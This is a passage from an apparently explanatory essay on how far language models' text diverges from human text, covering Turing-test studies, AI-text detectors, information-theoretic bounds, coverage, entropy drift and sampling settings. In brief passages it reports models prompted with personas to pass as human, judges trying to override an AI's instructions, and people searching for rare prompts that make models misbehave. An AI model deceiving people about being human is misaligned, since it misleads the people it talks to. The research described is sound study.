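3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token.
4. An ideal judge of GPT-4 would gain 0.14 nats per token, so the slowdown factor is between 5 and 14.

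The fourth step depends on the uncertain estimate of GPT-4's divergence, and using 0.08 instead of 0.14 lowers the range to about 3 to 8. The game also used models other than GPT-4, including AI21's Jurassic-2 and a model from Cohere. Jannai and colleagues gave each bot a character with a name, a job and often bad spelling. They added typing delays, supplied some bots with local news and weather, and programmed some to leave the chat if a player offended them. Many human players pretended to be bots. So neither the bots' messages nor the humans' resemble the text for which the scaling law predicts a loss.

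The second step treats the game like Wald's test, in which the judge reads until the evidence reaches a chosen level, but the game has a time limit. A judge who divides every log-likelihood ratio by ten still gets a sum with the same sign as an ideal judge's, and so guesses correctly exactly as often. At 0.14 nats per token, that would be about 95% of the time after 40 tokens. Shrinking the ratios therefore can't explain the players' results. Noticing only one token in s can, but s would have to be about 8 to 55 for a judge to be right 60% to 70% of the time after 30 to 50 tokens. The game's results are compatible with both Epoch's median and Liu's range.

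### Turning a successful judge into a better model

A judge who can tell the model's text from human text has found an error in the model's probabilities, which a developer can use the judge's answers to correct. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) prove in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?* how much this correction must lower the loss. Let f(x) be the probability that the judge answers "model" on text x. The judge's advantage a is the average of f over the model's texts minus its average over human texts. On an even mixture of the two, the judge is right with probability ½ + a/2, so a judge who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

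The correction makes suspicious texts less probable:

q′(x) = q(x) × e^(−a f(x)) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With an advantage of 0.5, a text that always draws the answer "model" has its probability multiplied by 0.61 before rescaling. The change in the loss on human text is

a × (average of f over human text) + ln Z

Since e^(−y) is at most 1 − y + y²/2 for positive y, ln Z is at most a²/2 − a × (average of f over model text). Adding the two expressions gives a change of at most −a² + a²/2, so the loss per text falls by at least a²/2. In the example, the loss falls by at least 0.125 nats per text, or 0.00125 nats per token if each text has 100 tokens.

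Nobody can compute Z over all possible texts, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also prove a version for single tokens. The judge sees a human-written opening followed by either the real next token or one the model chose. If the judge's average advantage is b, reweighting the model's next-token probabilities lowers the loss by at least b²/2 per token. A judge who is right 60% of the time therefore allows an improvement of at least 0.02 nats per token. Each correction lowers the loss, which can't fall below zero, so repeating the correction must eventually leave a model that this kind of judge can hardly distinguish from people. The researchers checked the next-token result on a small text generator, and its loss fell by at least the predicted amount.

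The theorem requires a model flexible enough to incorporate the correction. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling people's ages as equally likely from zero up to some maximum. The maximum with the lowest loss is 119, the age of the oldest living person, because any lower maximum would give her zero probability and make the loss infinite. About one simulated person in six is then over 100, which makes the simulation easy to detect. A lower maximum would look more realistic.

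Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, extend the result to judges who see k consecutive tokens after a human-written opening. If a judge has advantage a, the model's loss can be lowered by at least a²/(4k) per token. They conclude that a developer can rule out such judges without searching for them. If a slightly larger network, trained to its lowest possible loss, barely improves on a smaller one, then no small enough judge can tell the smaller network's text from human text, because building that judge into the network would have lowered the loss further. The theorem is about recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each size. Its bound on running time also grows exponentially with k.

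The same paper shows that the ordinary divergence limits how well a judge can detect the model's own text, even though the reverse divergence is unknown. For a divergence of D nats per token, any judge's advantage on windows of k tokens is at most √(kD/2). At 0.02 nats per token, no judge can be right more than 55% of the time about a single token, or 60% about four tokens in a row. At 100 tokens, the bound no longer rules out perfect accuracy. This limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, which also implies that if a judge has advantage a on whole texts, the total divergence is at least 2a² nats.

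The "Human or Not?" results therefore give a lower bound on divergence. Players answered "bot" for 60% of bots and 27% of people, an advantage of 0.33, so the bots' divergence from the human players was at least 0.22 nats per chat. Over 30 to 50 tokens, that is 0.004 to 0.007 nats per token, if the players relied only on the text. The results give no upper bound, because players may have missed most of the evidence.

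### What judges and detectors achieve

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test much as Turing described it. A judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose the one they believed to be human. The system won if the judge chose it. The 284 participants were students or paid online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. The result depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, but 36% when given only brief instructions to pass as human. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 56% and 38% with the same two prompts. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, won 23%.

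A perfect replica would win half its games. Winning 73% means judges could tell the two apart but usually mislabeled them, since reversing every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a human, and GPT-4.5 in character matched it better than most people did. Judges can produce this result by misreading the evidence, but a slowdown factor cannot, because dividing the evidence by a positive number never changes its direction.

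In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of the same conversations. The human figures below come from the original verdicts.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPTZero | 89% | Similar | Similar |

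GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was hardly affected by the persona, so the text contained evidence that people missed or misread. GPTZero was right on 77% of single conversations, an advantage of 0.55, so the AI systems' total divergence from the human participants was at least 0.6 nats per conversation. GPTZero missed some evidence too. It was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, while the two language models in the table identified ELIZA every time. DetectGPT, an older statistical detector, did no better than chance on the whole set.

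Results on conversation length are mixed and don't fit a constant slowdown factor, although a judge who accumulates evidence should do better with more conversation. Jones and Bergen repeated their test with a 15-minute limit and nearly three times as many messages. In character, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, so judges still did no better than chance. Against ELIZA, the online workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, close to the 84% expected if evidence built up steadily, though each measured figure comes from fewer than 100 games. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used simulated online discussions, found no significant overall effect of length. Accuracy peaked at eight posts and fell almost to chance at 16, perhaps because readers lost focus. Hager and colleagues also found no simple relationship between length and accuracy, for people or for machines.

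The closest experiment to a sequential test is a Finnish one, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), in which judges recorded their opinions during the games as well as at the end. Of the 178 assessments they made during 36 games, 37% were correct, 39% incorrect and 24% undecided. Their final verdicts were 47% correct and 44% incorrect. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference, but the results show no sign that evidence steadily built up in the right direction. People can do better in other settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which mixed several people and AI systems in group discussions, human participants were right 72% of the time and AI judges did worse.

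Software can run a sequential test without knowing either distribution. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes a detector that starts with imaginary money and bets, text by text, that the source is a language model. An existing detection method scores each text, and the program adjusts its bets based on earlier scores. If the source is human, the bets are fair or worse, so the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most one in 20. If the source is a model whose average score differs from people's, the money eventually passes any limit. The detector works faster when the score separates the two sources better, but it can't be faster than the ideal judge.

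### Chat tests and a base model's divergence

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with one prompt and 36% with another, although its pretraining loss was the same in both. A prompt changes the probabilities of everything the model writes, as does the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Win rates in these tests therefore depend on the whole system, including the persona, the assistant training and the artificial typing delay.

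Pretraining loss is also an average over web pages, books and code, whereas the human text in a Turing test comes from strangers typing short messages and trying to prove that they are human. A model could have a tiny divergence from one of these sources and a large one from the other. The judge also chooses what to ask. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges who typed nonsense or tried to override the AI's instructions were the most accurate. Such messages are rare in ordinary text, so a model's predictions after them barely affect its average loss.

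Even a well-matched test can only put a lower bound on the divergence, and only when a judge succeeds. GPTZero's results on the same conversations show that a judge's failure doesn't put an upper bound on it. A test of a base model would cut off human documents at random points and let the model continue them for a fixed number of tokens, with its probabilities unaltered. Trained judges or detectors would then compare its continuations with the real ones. Cao and Vempala's theorem applies to this setting, so each judge's success would prove that the base model's loss is still above the entropy rate by a calculable amount.

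## What does a small divergence guarantee about the model's own text?

Pinsker's inequality limits how well a judge can tell the model's text from people's. It also limits how much the two can differ in how often they have any yes-or-no property, such as containing a false statement, a working program or an insult, because a judge could base the verdict on that property alone. The limit is useful only at divergences far below any that researchers have estimated for a real model.

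### A limit on every property

Choose any property of texts of n tokens. Let a be the probability that a person's text has it, b the probability that the model's text has it, and d the divergence per token. Then

|a − b| ≤ √(nd/2)

The proof has two steps. By the chain rule, the total divergence over the text is nd. Recording only whether a text has the property throws information away, and that cannot increase the divergence, so

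a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ nd

The left side is also at least 2(a − b)². Both expressions are zero when b equals a. As b moves away from a, the left side grows at the rate |b − a|/(b(1 − b)) and 2(a − b)² grows at the rate 4|b − a|. Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, the first rate is always at least as large as the second.

The inequality guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 for every property of a 1,000-token text only if the divergence is at most 0.00002 nats per token. The estimates for Chinchilla, 0.12 to 0.25, are at least 6,000 times larger, and at 0.12 the inequality no longer limits the gap after 17 tokens. Liu's formula for reducible loss reaches 0.00002 at about 10⁵⁰ training operations, some 10²⁵ times his figure for GPT-4. No fit can support an extrapolation that long, but it shows how strict the condition is.

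The two-outcome inequality gives a tighter limit for things that people never write. For these, a is zero, so the inequality becomes ln(1/(1 − b)) ≤ nd, and b is at most 1 − e^(−nd).

| Divergence per token | Total over 1,000 tokens | Largest gap for any property | Largest share of texts with something people never write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 140 | No limit | Almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 | 63% |
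| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 9.5% |
| 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.0% |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

The same limits apply to the average of any score between 0 and 1. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar bound for scores such as the coherence of a text or the correctness of a proof. The bound uses the Hellinger distance, whose square is the sum of (√p(x) − √q(x))² over all texts. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance stays finite even when the model gives zero probability to something people write.

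### Competence and faults carry over together

Barnett and Besiroglu base their forecasting method on the assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence". They argue that if nobody can tell a model from the real thing, it must be at least as competent. Their example is a model that writes long, new code bases like those on GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether the code compiles. Such a model has learned basic programming, at least in a functional sense.

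Suppose that 40% of human solutions to a set of programming problems pass their tests, and that the model's total divergence over a solution is 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the model's solutions pass between 30% and 50% of the time, however the model produces them. A small divergence keeps the model's success rate close to that of the people who write in the given context. If one contributor in a hundred can prove a certain theorem and nothing in the prompt indicates who is writing, a perfect replica proves it about one time in a hundred.

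A small divergence guarantees more than a judge's failure to spot the model does. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) ranks agent A at least as high as agent B if A can pass for B in conversation with a judge of B's type, meaning that the judge is right at most slightly more than half the time. Mitropolsky argues that A can then do everything B can, but only to the extent that the judge can evaluate. A flawed proof passes if the judge can't find the flaw. A small divergence has no such exception, because whether a proof is valid is a property of the text, even if no reader can check it.

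Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that a program can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human, and give the example of one that plays Go very well but quite unlike a human. Such a program is also a problem for Mitropolsky's ranking, which treats any two agents as comparable. If the program and a human master can't pass for each other, the ranking places neither above the other.

The same inequality means that the model also reproduces human faults. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a theoretical study of learning by imitation, compares the imitator with an arbitrary expert, who may be a bad one. If 3% of the answers on a medical forum recommend something dangerous, a perfect replica of the forum gives dangerous advice 3% of the time. It also reproduces lies and popular myths as often as people write them, and in the same contexts.

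An imperfect replica may produce rare faults much more often than people do. Suppose one human text in 10,000 contains instructions for causing serious harm. With a total divergence of 0.02 nats, the two-outcome inequality allows the model to write such instructions in up to about 2% of its texts, 200 times the human rate. The limit comes close to the human rate only when the total divergence is about as small as that rate. At 0.0001 nats, which is a ten-millionth of a nat per token in a text of 1,000 tokens, the model's rate can be at most about three times the human one.

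### Nonsense that hardly affects the loss

A simple example shows that the limit for things people never write cannot be tightened. If a model inserts a piece of nonsense with probability 0.001 at each token and otherwise copies the human source exactly, it gives every human token 0.999 times its probability in the human source. The divergence is then −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats per token. But the chance that a 1,000-token text contains no nonsense is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so 63% of the model's texts of that length contain some.

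The reverse divergence is infinite if people never write the nonsense and finite if they occasionally do, but nearly as many of the model's texts contain it in the second case as in the first.

Cutting the rate of nonsense a hundredfold would reduce the share of spoiled texts from 63% to 1%, but it would lower the loss by less than 0.001 nats per token. A developer who watched only the loss would have little chance of noticing the difference.

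Leaving something out can affect the loss even less. Suppose one human document in 10,000 reports a rare side effect of a medicine, and a model gives each such document a thousandth of its true probability, so that it writes one only once in ten million documents. Its divergence would be about 0.0006 nats per document, or 0.0000006 per token if a document has 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality does not rule this out, because lowering the total probability of these reports by just under 0.0001 removes nearly all of them.

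### Coverage

Omissions matter especially for the training that follows pretraining. In a common method of reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses to a problem, the responses are checked, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the base model almost never writes a successful response, there is little to reinforce. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies Best-of-N, a simpler method that draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. It too requires a model that writes successful responses often enough for some to appear in the sample.

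For this purpose, they measure how often the model makes a human response at least N times too rare:

coverage failure at N = human probability that p(response given prompt) / q(response given prompt) ≥ N

The divergence is the average, over human text, of the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the human distribution to its probability under the model. The coverage failure is the probability that this ratio is very large, so the two measures can rank models differently. Chen and colleagues prove that a low coverage failure is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. The theory is less complete for reinforcement learning, though they note that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary there too.

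A hypothetical narrow model copies people except that it makes 1% of their responses e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times too rare. A hypothetical noisy model writes nonsense 90% of the time and otherwise copies people exactly.

| | Narrow model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence per response | 0.29 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Responses that are nonsense | None | 90% |
| Coverage failure at N = 100 | 1% | 0 |

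The narrow model has a much lower loss than the noisy model and writes much better text. But if the missing 1% includes the only correct proofs of the hardest problems, the narrow model won't produce one in any practical number of attempts. Among 100 responses from the noisy model, about ten are as good as a person's, and a reliable checker can pick out the best. A developer choosing a starting point for later training might therefore prefer the noisy model despite its higher loss.

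The divergence does limit the coverage failure to at most D/(ln N − 1), where D is the total divergence over the response and N is the number of attempts. This guarantee is weak for long responses. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response has a total divergence of 5 nats, so the limit falls to 10% only when N reaches e⁵¹, or about 10²² attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that for some pairs of distributions no better bound is possible.

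Next-token training often gives much better coverage than this worst case. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the source has two possible responses, and the rare one has probability 0.001. With 500 training examples, there is a 61% chance that none contains the rare response. If none does, a model fitted to them gives that response zero probability. The divergence is then infinite, even though the missing response makes up only 0.1% of the source's output. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy as training data grow, without depending on response length.

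They also trained models on an artificial graph-reasoning task. They knew the source's exact probabilities, so they could compute both divergence and coverage, which nobody can do with real text. At the end of training, the divergence was proportional to the length of the problems, but the coverage failure did not depend on length. During training, the divergence fell steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than divergence did, and choosing among saved versions of the model by tournament gave a better model than choosing the one with the lowest divergence.

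### When the model reads its own output

The model that inserts nonsense returns at once to imitating human text. A worse model might write only gibberish after its first mistake. Its loss would be exactly the same, because pretraining measures predictions only after human text, which never contains that first piece of nonsense. But a model that writes at length must continue from its own words, so in 1,000-token texts an average of 37% of the worse model's tokens would be gibberish, compared with 0.1% for the model that recovers.

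A developer can check for this kind of drift without knowing the entropy of human text. A perfect replica would be as uncertain about its own text as about human text, so the entropy of its output would equal its loss on human text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared the two and found that entropy rose as models wrote. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human test text, and the corresponding figure for its own long outputs was 61.2, an increase from 3.17 to 4.11 nats per token. For three other models of the period, trained on news text, the figures rose from 58.3 to 93.1, from 29.8 to 49.4 and from 28.1 to 34.7.

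Braverman and colleagues also proved that a low loss doesn't rule this out. They took a model with a divergence of at most ε per token and made it output a uniformly random sequence with probability ε, which raises the divergence only slightly. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of M, they showed that the entropy of the generated text can differ from the loss by at most about

√(2ε(T + 1)) × ln M nats per token

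With 1,000 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the bound allows a difference of 2.2 nats even when ε is 0.00002. They found that the bound can't be improved in the worst case. They also described a correction that would both remove the mismatch and lower the loss. The correction raises the probability of each whole text to a power and rescales the results, but nobody can compute the rescaling over all possible texts.

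Larger models have improved less than one might expect. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model was given the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, entropy kept rising on the models' own text, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

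For the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the mismatch shrank as models grew, scaling as model size to the power −0.13 on prose (Wikipedia passages and stories) and −0.35 on code. At those rates, reducing it tenfold would require a model about 50 million times larger for prose and about 700 times larger for code. For the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, size made almost no difference on prose.

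Cao and colleagues use a simplified model to explain the contrast. It derails whenever it writes a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of writing such a token falls in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 1/α − 1. For code, they measured α at about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance barely falls, because more training text keeps adding new rare tokens. The predictions match the measurements fairly well, but with only three collections of text, the agreement could be a coincidence.

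Entropy can warn of problems in a model's text, but it is a poor measure of quality. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudumbai and Bell, 2024) argues that the average surprisal a model assigns to its own long outputs converges to the average entropy of its next-token probabilities. One long sample is therefore enough to estimate that entropy. The paper also points out that perplexity can be used to compare models on one text, but not to tell which of several texts suits a model best. A text that repeats one phrase forever may have a lower perplexity than anything the model would normally write.

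### Do errors have to grow with length?

Researchers long expected imitation to get rapidly worse on long tasks. A learner that makes mistakes at a small share of steps soon reaches a situation the expert never faced, where it makes more mistakes. A classic analysis found that, in the worst case, the total loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

Foster and colleagues show that this need not happen when the learner minimises the log loss, as language models do. Suppose that one of K candidate models is the true source and that training picks the candidate with the lowest loss on m complete texts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

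squared Hellinger distance between whole texts ≤ 2 ln(K/δ)/m

If ln(K/δ) is 1,000 and there are a million training texts, the squared distance is at most 0.002, however long the texts are. By Rohatgi and colleagues' bound, the model's average on any score between 0 and 1 is then at most 0.045 below the human average.

The nonsense example shows why the guarantee need not depend on the text's length. A longer text gives a model more opportunities to insert nonsense, but it also gives training more evidence that people don't. A candidate that inserts it once in 1,000 tokens gives each 1,000-token human text only 37% of its true probability, and after a few dozen training texts, the probability it gives them all together is a tiny fraction of the true one. For experts who always act the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove a stronger result. Until their first disagreement,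 the imitator and the expert are in the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever is in control. After that point, the imitator can lose at most the full score for the task.

The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- One of the candidates must match the source exactly.
- The same parameters must make the predictions at every position, as they do in a Transformer.
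- The score for a whole text must have a fixed range however long the text is.

No real model is likely to match the human source exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without an exact match, log-loss training can pick a model whose squared distance from the source grows in proportion to length, even though a much closer candidate exists. They prove that every training objective that adds up a score for each token has this weakness in the worst case. Other methods avoid it in principle, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating it for one simple family of models.

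Experiments by Foster and colleagues fit this division. Networks that learned from a simulated walker and an Atari player did no worse on longer runs. When the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order, errors increased with length. Longer sequences required a more complex expert, as measured by the size of its network's weights, which made them harder to learn to imitate. In related work, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives an upper limit on accumulated error when each token depends mainly on nearby tokens, and a lower limit when dependencies span the whole text.

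A model can also fail at a long task because its earlier mistakes lead it to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave assistant models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, a model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If a model is always 99% accurate per step and cannot correct mistakes, it should complete 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, it should complete 693. Yet Qwen3-32B, almost perfect on the first step, dropped below 50% within 15 steps.

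To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reasoned step by step before answering were not affected, and by 2025 GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Long runs can also succeed without such reasoning if the steps are easy enough. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a 2026 paper, reports that models of the same family accurately maintained a counter that went up by one each turn.

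Sinha and colleagues suspect that this behaviour comes from training to predict the most likely continuation. If so, part of it is faithful imitation. In human text, a page with several arithmetic mistakes probably has a careless author, who will make more. A perfect replica that happened to make a few mistakes would therefore become more likely to make others, just as the population model of Ann and Bob becomes more like Ann after writing "whilst". Across all its texts, mistakes would still occur at the human rate, but they could become steadily more frequent within a single text.

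### Sampling settings

All these guarantees apply to text drawn from the model's own probabilities, but developers usually alter those probabilities when the model writes. The most common setting they use is the temperature. A program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens.

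Take a perfect replica of the people who complete "See you" with "tomorrow", "later" and "soon".

| Temperature | Tomorrow | Later | Soon | Entropy of the output | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.802 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.355 | 0.186 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No limit |

At a temperature of 0.5, the replica's divergence is more than twice that of the imperfect model with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three words. The replica's pretraining loss applies only to the first row.

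Other settings remove unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. If the nonsense in the earlier example is spread thinly over many strings, this removes nearly all of it. It also removes rare words that people do write, which makes the ordinary divergence infinite. The resulting text may well look better, even though its distribution is further from the human one by the measure that pretraining uses.

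Cao and colleagues found this trade-off in real models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced the excess entropy but raised the loss on human text. Training the models to follow instructions had the same two effects, and left the largest models with too little entropy. They also prove that adjusting each token's probability according to how much uncertainty would follow it can remove the entropy mismatch without raising the loss. But their procedure isn't practical, because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

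Sampling settings also change which human abilities and faults appear. Suppose 70% of people answer a question correctly and the rest give various wrong answers. A perfect replica is right 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, but always right at a temperature close to 0, which makes it more accurate than the people it imitates. If 60% of people instead repeat the same myth, the replica repeats it every time at the low temperature, and its accuracy falls to zero.

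### Prompts unlike human text

The divergence is measured only on contexts that people write. Rohatgi and colleagues' guarantees similarly assume that prompts come from the same fixed distribution in training and in use, but a user's prompt may be rare in that distribution or absent from it.

As with rare speakers in a population, the guarantee is weaker for prompts that are rarer in human text. If a kind of opening has share w of human text and the total divergence is D, the divergence of what follows that opening is at most D/w. When D is 0.02 nats, the probability that a text has any given property, averaged over all openings, differs by at most 0.1 between the model and humans. But if an opening begins only one human text in 10,000, the divergence after it can be as high as 200 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then puts no limit on how much the probabilities differ. People who search for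 prompts that make the model misbehave are looking for such openings.

Even a perfect replica may not do what a user wants, because it continues text as the people who wrote it would. After an exam question, the most likely continuation may be the next question, so the replica may not write an answer even if it could write a correct one in another context. Its measured success rate therefore depends on finding a prompt that people would follow with an answer.

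For a context that people never write, such as a long string of random symbols, the human source has no next-token probabilities. The model still assigns probabilities and generates text, but its divergence from human text, however small, doesn't limit what it generates there.

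## Is predicting human text harder than writing it?

People write without calculating the probability of their next word, and few could state it if asked. A language model has to calculate that probability at every position, even where the writer chose a word for reasons that aren't in the text. Someone can therefore write ordinary English and still be poor at predicting what other people write.

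Suppose a person guesses how others complete "See you", and gives "tomorrow", "later" and "soon" probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the guesser's loss is

0.986 = 0.802 (entropy) + 0.184 (the guesser's divergence)

The model that gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.887 nats, which is 0.099 nats below the guesser's loss and 0.085 nats above the entropy. Despite the higher loss, the guesser may say "tomorrow" exactly as often as everyone else does.

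"Human-level loss" can therefore mean either the loss of a human guesser or the loss of a perfect replica of human writers, which is the entropy rate. Human guessers' loss is probably well above that rate. Cover and King's subjects, who bet on the next letter of a biography, had a loss of 1.34 bits per character. Chinchilla's loss on web pages is about half that. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model can clearly have a lower loss than human guessers and still diverge from human writers by an unknown amount.

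### People against models at the same game

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models on the same collection of web pages. In the first game, 60 people read a random passage one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the correct one. They were right 29% of the time across 18,530 guesses, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

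The players had not studied how the tokenizer splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. The researchers could not tell whether it shrank because awkward tokens had held the players back or because the filter had removed rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Accuracy ignores how confident a guess is, so a second game tried to measure people's loss. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. If h is a person's probability for each token, then

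1/h(real token) = sum over all tokens of h(token)/h(real token)

For the guesser above, when the real word is "tomorrow", the ratios are 1, 1 and 0.5. They add up to 2.5, and 1 divided by 2.5 is the probability, 0.4. Players saw the real next token beside one proposed by GPT-2-small, and chose one of 11 percentages, from 1% to 99%, for the chance that a particular one of the two was real. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum of the ratios from about ten such proposals per passage, giving more weight to tokens that GPT-2-small rarely proposes. The 54 players made 1,640 comparisons, and their estimated perplexity was higher than GPT-2-small's.

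This measure is very sensitive to how well people handle extreme probabilities. Suppose a player agrees with GPT-2-small about nine of ten proposals, and the tenth is a token to which GPT-2-small assigns 1/500 of the real token's probability. The most extreme answer available is 99 to 1, and choosing it makes the player's estimated loss 0.34 nats higher than GPT-2-small's. Choosing 90% instead of 99% makes it 1.87 nats higher. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that poor calibration probably accounts for part of the human result, and that some players found the scoring hard to follow. The estimate also errs in the other direction, because ten proposals usually miss some tokens that would add to the sum, which makes the estimated loss too low. In their abstract, they claim only that people are worse than models such as GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, and the accuracy results support that better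 than the perplexity estimate does.

Readers of the original post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, raised further objections. One pointed out that the Go players AlphaGo beat had trained for years and were the best of a large population, whereas the players in these games were beginners. Another argued that the brain may predict language very well internally but be unable to report its predictions in an unfamiliar game, just as GPT-3 would play badly if it had to answer by operating a robot body. A third replied that people may be excellent at predicting what matters to them, such as a speaker's meaning or mood, but poor at predicting which of two equivalent phrasings comes next, which heavily affects the loss. The games measure only the predictions that people can report, so their results cannot be used to choose between these views.

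*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge. That may well be why, but the advantage still counts, because knowing more facts is a legitimate way to lower the loss.

Most newer comparisons instead test whether models predict what people would guess. In a cloze test, many people each supply the next word of an unfinished text, and the share who give a particular word is its cloze probability. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia and found that most of the models underestimated the probability of people's answers by several orders of magnitude. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT also reproduced the spread of people's answers poorly. People take longer to read words they did not expect, so a model's probabilities can also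 be used to predict reading times. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), these reading-time predictions improve as models get better at predicting words, but beyond a certain point they get worse. The paper suggests that models may draw on far more memory than readers have.

These results don't measure divergence from the human source. If 90% of people guess "tomorrow" as the next word because it is the obvious answer, but writers use it only 70% of the time, a model that matches the writers perfectly will give it a probability of 70%, not the guessers' 90%.

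### Why the Direct Approach does not depend on human guessing

A reader of Epoch's proposal objected that people predict tokens far worse than any GPT model, so a low loss could hardly indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett answered that the approach depends on whether people can tell long texts by a model from long texts by people, and has almost nothing to do with their ability to predict tokens. The calculation subtracts the entropy rate from the model's loss and doesn't use a human guesser's loss.

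Barnett compares a language model to a robot that learns tennis by imitating human players. Most people would call the robot human-level when it plays as well as a person, not when it predicts an expert's next muscle movement better than a person can. The comparison fairly describes what people want from a model. It also means that one system can be better than people on one measure and worse on the other. GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than people do, yet its larger versions were better at prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing coherently requires only one reasonable continuation, whereas predicting well requires the right probabilities for all of them.

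### Yudkowsky's argument and the replies

Predicting human text may take more ability than writing it, because the writer may know something that the predictor has to work out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore rejects the inference that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it (*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, 2023). For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list could start from the factors and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to predict the factors from the product. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the method.

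Mistakes are a subtler example of text that is harder to predict than to write. A person can make an error without expecting to, but to predict which error a particular person will make, a model needs to know both the right answer and that person's habits. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human.

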